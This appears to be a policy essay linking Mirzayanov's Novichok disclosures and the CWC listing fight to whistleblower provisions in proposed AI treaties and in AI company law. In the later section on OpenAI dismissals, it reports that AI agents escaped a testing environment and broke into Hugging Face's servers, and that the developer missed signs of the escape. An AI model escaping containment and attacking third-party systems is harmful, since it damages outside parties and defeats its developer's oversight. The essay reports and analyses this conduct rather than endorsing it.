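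In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Russia answered in November with its own five-part proposal. The OPCW's Executive Council accepted the Western proposal in January 2019 and voted down the Russian one in February, largely because the OPCW's staff had found that one part did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the annual conference of all members. Russia dropped the disputed part, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus.

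The Western proposal added two large families of Novichok agents. The Russian proposal overlapped with it and also added one more Novichok agent and two families of a different kind of poison. Kelle traces those two families, which were also listed, to patents that the US Army received in the 1980s.

The OPCW's documents on the change do not call any of these chemicals Novichok. This probably made consensus easier, because Russia could agree to restrict them without admitting that Soviet chemists had developed them as weapons.

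Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not list Novichok agents in the 25 years between the two chemists' disclosure and the Salisbury attack, and then agreed to list them less than 21 months after the attack. The disclosure made Russia's denials less believable in 2018, but there is little sign that it brought the listing closer before then.

### Navalny and the later programme

The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020 according to McLeish, or 20 June according to Kelle. On 20 August the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. A German laboratory found a Novichok agent in his samples, and laboratories in France and Sweden confirmed the finding. The OPCW reported that the poison resembled some of the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list.

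Kelle concludes that no list can be complete, and recommends that members reaffirm the general purpose criterion. The chemical weapons specialists Gregory Koblentz and Stefano Costanzi, whose article the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarises, would rather improve the lists by covering whole families of agents and ingredients, with software to help officials apply the rules. Their approach would catch more chemicals in routine checks, but it would still depend on states declaring what they make.

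The Navalny case also showed that the criterion has little effect when the accused state does not cooperate. Russian doctors gave a working diagnosis of a metabolic disorder, and investigators said they had found no evidence of a crime. Russia asked the OPCW to consider sending experts, then called off the visit in December 2020. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members put four questions to Russia under the treaty's clarification procedure. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's view, did not address the questions. Fifty-five members repeated the request that November but did not ask for a challenge inspection.

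Journalists had meanwhile found evidence that the weapons work had continued. In October 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat named a military medical institute in St Petersburg and Scientific Center Signal as leaders of Novichok research since 2010. According to McLeish, Bellingcat said the two had "stayed out of the focus of Western intelligence services". That December, Bellingcat and its partners reported that an FSB unit specialising in poisons had followed Navalny since 2017. Navalny phoned one of the unit's members under a false identity and drew out details of the operation. The FSB described the call as a provocation that would have been impossible without foreign help.

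Investigators differ on whether Russia's Novichok work ever stopped. The article *Russia still using chemical weapons in battle, experts say* cites Bellingcat's conclusion that the programme carried on "long beyond the officially announced closure date". But Dossier Center's *Ужасы нашего городка* describes a wider Soviet-era programme of chemical and biological weapons research that was half-forgotten until about 2016, when Putin signed a new strategy for the field. Both accounts may be right if a small group kept working on Novichok agents throughout.

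The arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg sees Russia's poisonings as a pattern. He told CBRNe World (2026) that their main purpose was to kill the victim, "Just like a bullet", rather than to send a message. CISSM's *The Unravelling of the Chemical Weapons Convention* summarises his broader argument that Russia openly disregards the treaty and has tried to undermine the OPCW.

According to Particle.news's summary of a new interview, Mirzayanov, now in his nineties, also said that Russia is developing agents that are harder to detect. He left the institute more than thirty years ago, so this is only an informed opinion. He also doubted that Novichok had poisoned Navalny and suggested a different agent. In 2020 he had apologised to Navalny for his part in creating Novichok (The Moscow Times, *Novichok Creator Apologizes to Alexei Navalny*, 2020). He may have changed his mind, or in the interview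 he may have meant Navalny's death in prison in February 2024, which a multinational investigation later linked to a completely different type of poison.

### A right and a duty to report

In 1993, while Russia was still preparing to try Mirzayanov, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the wartime atomic bomb project, proposed a more formal role for insiders. His essay *Societal Verification* argued that inspectors and satellites could never guarantee that a state had hidden no nuclear weapons, so its citizens should help to watch it. He proposed that a disarmament treaty require every member to pass a law making it both a right and a civic duty to report suspected violations to an international authority. An employee accused of disloyalty could then answer that the law required the report. In 1997, lawyers and scientists drafted a model nuclear weapons convention that added protection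 for people who report.

The CWC requires member states to criminalize banned activities, but it does not require anyone to report them or to protect people who do. Only a member state can request a challenge inspection. Inspectors may interview a site's staff, but only in the presence of representatives of the inspected state. Even if the treaty had been in force in 1992, Mirzayanov would have faced a secrets charge and had no protected way to take his evidence to the OPCW.

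A confidential channel might have prevented the dispute over his book. Without publishing the structures, Mirzayanov could have given them to the OPCW's scientists, who could have compared them with whatever information member governments were willing to share.

The hardest objection to societal verification is that it needs a government willing to obey its own reporting law, and such a government is less likely to run a secret weapons programme. Mirzayanov benefited from a brief period in which Russian newspapers and courts could resist the security service. A treaty could partly answer the objection by promising asylum abroad, which the BND's informant reportedly requested, but an employee would still have to get out of the country.

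False reports are another danger. Leitenberg told the Dossier Center that a false allegation is the second-worst thing for the ban on biological weapons, after a true one, because every member hears that someone is cheating and "getting away with it". An international recipient would therefore have to check reports before publicising them, and a state with something to hide could obstruct the checks.

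Employees may also not know enough to report anything. In The Insider's *We were told we were developing antidotes*, Nadezhda Zavyalova describes working from 2012 to 2014 for a company that shared an address with the St Petersburg military institute. She tested poisons and antidotes on rats, while military staff brought new substances in briefcases. She did not prepare the poisons and often did not know what they were. She read about the institute's suspected link to Novichok only after she left Russia in 2022, and then realised that she had worked at a military facility.

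Even a well-informed report can fail if its recipient prefers to keep quiet. According to the German account, the BND's informant gave physical proof to people who could test it, but the governments that received the results put their relations with Yeltsin first. The OPCW might have done better, but it answers to its member states, which have included Russia since 1997.

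## Insider reporting in AI treaty proposals and AI company law, 2024 to 2026

None of the published proposals for an AI treaty appears to mention Mirzayanov. Their precedents come from securities law, nuclear inspections and the Chemical Weapons Convention. But several rely on insiders to describe work that foreign governments can't see for themselves, which is how Foliant was exposed.

### From cash rewards to asylum

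Most of the proposals would limit the training of very capable AI models, which takes thousands of specialised chips. Satellites and power records may reveal a large data centre, but they show little about what its chips are computing and are almost useless for detecting the work of a small research group.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) listed whistleblowers among ten ways to detect violations. They classed whistleblowers, like satellites, as national technical means, because a government can receive an insider's report without the suspected state's permission. Their model was the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme, through which three Merrill Lynch insiders received $83 million after the bank paid a $415 million settlement in 2016. They noted that a state might defeat such a programme by keeping the project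 small and secret or by physically stopping employees from contacting anyone, and they suggested regular in-person interviews to counter the second tactic.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assumed that the violator would be a rich and capable state. They judged whistleblower programmes "likely to be effective" and added guarantees of asylum and reporting channels that can withstand surveillance.

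The fullest legal text is Article X of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty built around the United States and China. It protects people who in good faith give the treaty's members credible information about a violation. This protection extends to suppliers, public officials and the informant's family. Members may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison these people, and a non-disclosure agreement can't bind them. Mistreating a whistleblower breaches the treaty. Members must also offer asylum, travel documents and a secure route out.

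The drafters wrote these protections because the nuclear inspection system has none. One of their precedents is an American law from 1992, the year Mirzayanov was arrested, that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with nuclear, chemical or biological expertise. The scientists did not have to report anything to qualify.

Article X also covers activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, whether or not they violate another part of the treaty. That would help an insider in Mirzayanov's position, who knew of something dangerous that no binding rule yet prohibited. However, Article X protects reports to the treaty's members and their joint body, not to newspapers, so it would not have protected "Poisoned Policy". A credible report can lead to an inspection within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's executive council agrees by consensus, so a suspected state with a seat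 on the council could block the inspection. Another version of the draft requires only a majority.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reviewed 28 ways to verify a ban on AI research and concluded that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against secret projects. He cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models needed fewer than eight top-end chips to develop, which is too few to detect reliably. He also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that their organisation is doing no banned research. This would take few resources, though he expects a highly competent cheat to evade it.

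These are expert judgements about programmes that nobody has run against a hostile state. A regulator could enforce the law against the Merrill Lynch informants' employer, but an informant in a secret state project would be reporting on the same state that enforces the law.

### An office near the laboratory

An employee under surveillance may be unable to get a message out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that ordinary encryption does not help someone who works on camera or whose computer the state has compromised. They propose that inspectors run a physically secure office near the developer's, and that the treaty require the developer to send relevant employees there regularly. Everyone could stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit would not give an informant away.

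The developer might send the wrong people. Inspectors could check visitors against publication records and social media, and ask them questions that someone in the stated job should be able to answer. An impostor would also have a chance to confess.

Employees who visit the office can help the inspectors even if they know of no violation. Under the treaty, the developer would have declared how it was using its chips. Employees read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work and tell the inspectors whether they are accurate. To protect trade secrets, the developer loads the material onto one computer, and a representative of each side supervises from where neither can see the screen. The inspectors may extract only a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint that shows whether the employee read the same declaration the inspectors received.

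The two sides would agree beforehand on what an employee may disclose. Employees could describe a violation and give investigators leads, but not hand over copies of models, data or code. The developer could ask its staff afterwards whether the inspectors had pressed them for trade secrets. Financial rewards would go only to people whose allegations the inspectors could confirm independently, which should discourage made-up claims.

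Baker and colleagues concede that a determined state might still defeat whistleblower programmes by dividing up the work so that few people understand it, and choosing those people for their loyalty. They therefore call the programmes' effectiveness unclear, even though the programmes need no new technology.

### How many people have to know

A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know of it, as a calculation with invented probabilities illustrates. Suppose that N people know of a violation and each independently reports it with probability p. The chance that nobody reports is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 0.5%, the chance of at least one report is about 78% for 300 people and 10% for 20. To match the larger group, each person in the smaller one would have to be about 14 times as likely to report, which is a probability of roughly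 7%.

A project that makes no effort to limit its numbers could plausibly involve three hundred people. *An International Agreement* reports 470 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and 199 authors on the paper for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. It also quotes an Amazon research head who said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a leading model.

One report may not be enough, since in September 1992 Mirzayanov had no second witness to the secret part of his story. On the same assumptions, the chance of two or more reports is about 44% with 300 people and under 0.5% with 20.

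The formula probably overstates the chance of a report from a large group, because colleagues do not decide independently. They have the same employer and hear the same threats, and each may wait for someone else to go first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the security service has frightened everybody into silence, and that otherwise each person reports with probability 1%. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one report from 300 people falls to 48%, and adding staff cannot raise it above 50%. For 20 people, the chance barely changes. Dependence can also make reporting more likely, as when Zheleznyakov came forward to support the two chemists after they spoke out in 1992.

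Automation would also reduce N. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. A secret project might then need chips but hardly any researchers who could report it.

### Mirzayanov at the secure office

If the chemical weapons treaty had been in force in 1991, with an inspectors' office of this kind in Moscow, Mirzayanov could have described the new agent to the inspectors while he still worked at GosNIIOKhT, without his superiors learning which visitor had talked. He would not have needed to go to a newspaper, and the security ministry would have had no published article to prosecute him for. The inspectors would also have met his colleagues and could have compared their accounts privately.

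Having insiders check declarations would have suited this case particularly well if Russia had left the new agents out of its declaration, as Mirzayanov warned it would. A chemist who read the declaration could have told the inspectors it was incomplete, but Nadezhda Zavyalova could not have, because she often did not know what she was testing.

The limits on disclosure might have hindered inspectors. Mirzayanov withheld the formula from the public, but inspectors would have needed it to recognise the agent in a sample. Russia would presumably have tried to exclude formulas from what insiders could disclose, just as an AI developer would with its code.

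The office also would not have helped Mirzayanov much after he left the institute in early 1992, unless the treaty covered former employees. The institute could have left the Foliant staff off the list of relevant people, and the inspectors might not have known enough to object. The inspectors might also have told their governments and achieved nothing more, as the BND's informant reportedly did. Russia would also have had to accept an office whose purpose was to let its weapons scientists talk to foreigners.

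### What the law protects at an AI company

Mirzayanov risked prison, while an employee of a private AI developer usually risks a job and some shares, which can be worth a great deal. Bullock and Arnold (2025) recount how OpenAI pressed departing staff in 2024 to sign very broad promises of silence or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the terms. A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about serious risks.

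OpenAI later published a whistleblowing policy, which Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes as quite general and lacking detail on specific protections. Protecting insiders is harder when they report acts that endanger the public but break no law, as Mirzayanov did. At a US Senate hearing in September 2024, William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, discussed what legal protection such insiders need, according to UntoldMag.

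Lawmakers have since partly addressed his concerns. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that California's governor signed SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, in September 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support. It apparently had not become law by late 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new session begins in January 2027. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

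| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | EU whistleblower directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Apparently not passed | In force; the extension to the AI Act dates from August 2026 |
| A capability that is concealed but lawful | Covered if it poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe | Covered if the company fails to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Generally not covered, because a report must concern a breach or an evasion of the rules |
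| Who may receive a report | State attorney general, federal authorities, responsible people inside the company | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, the employer | The employer or a public authority; the public under certain conditions |
| Classified work | Federal secrecy law still applies | Federal secrecy law would still apply | National rules on classified information take priority |

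SB 53 comes closest to what Saunders wanted, but its special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Mirzayanov, whose job was to help keep a weapons program secret, might not have qualified. Other employees in California can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal acts. The danger must also amount to a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. An employee who knew only that an unreleased model was far more capable than the public believed would have to argue that the gap was itself dangerous, or that the company had broken the law by misleading people about it.

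The EU rules allow employees to report to a wider range of recipients, including the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But the AI Act mainly regulates models that a company puts on the European market, and it exempts systems built solely for military or national security purposes. A powerful model that a developer used only internally might fall outside the Act, in which case employees would have no breach to report.

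### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers soon raised the question of who may receive an insider's report. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

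OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

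Neither side has published what the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because a person with permission to talk to an evaluator can still share more than that permission covers. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company might reasonably keep secret.

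*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* distinguishes reports to an employer, to a government body and to anyone else, and METR belongs in the last group along with the press. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, wrote on X that Californian law protects reports only to the employer or the government, and that it probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety organisations. His view has a sensible basis, since a company can't keep any secret if each employee may choose an outside confidant. But under that rule, an employee who notices that an invited evaluator is missing something has no protected way to tell the evaluator directly.

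The dismissals also reveal less than Mirzayanov's prosecution did, because a company can dismiss someone for mishandling a file that contains nothing dangerous. But the three researchers could publish their side immediately, and Congressman Greg Casar promised to demand answers from OpenAI.

A government can also investigate and sue a company. California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the week of the dismissals and sued it in November over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If that is right, no insider could have reported the attack while it was happening. Unlike the chemists at GosNIIOKhT, who knew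 they had made a poison, an AI developer's staff may not know what their model can do or is doing.

### METR's access to Anthropic

If AI companies agree to give outside evaluators access, the evaluators could find hidden capabilities without an insider having to defy their employer. Nolan reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it would let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices and assess its models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had given METR and another research group, Redwood Research, six days of access, and critics complained that the time and access were too limited.

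METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that Anthropic had invited corrected the company's public account of its progress, so no employee had to risk dismissal to do it.

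But readers could not check most of the correction. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and the redaction resembles the chemists' decision to withhold their formula, except that here the organisation under examination chose what to withhold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its internal threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

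An Anthropic employee who had noticed the understatement in August might have been protected for telling California's attorney general about it, if the employee's job was covered and the report seemed seriously misleading about catastrophic risk. The employee would not have been protected for going to METR without the company's permission.

METR can examine only what a developer lets it see, so a developer that wanted to hide a model could refuse the visit or leave the model out. An employee can tell a regulator that the model exists. If a government took over the project and classified it, METR would need the government's permission to enter. The employee would be much closer to Mirzayanov's position, bound by secrecy laws instead of a company policy and working for the state that could prosecute them.
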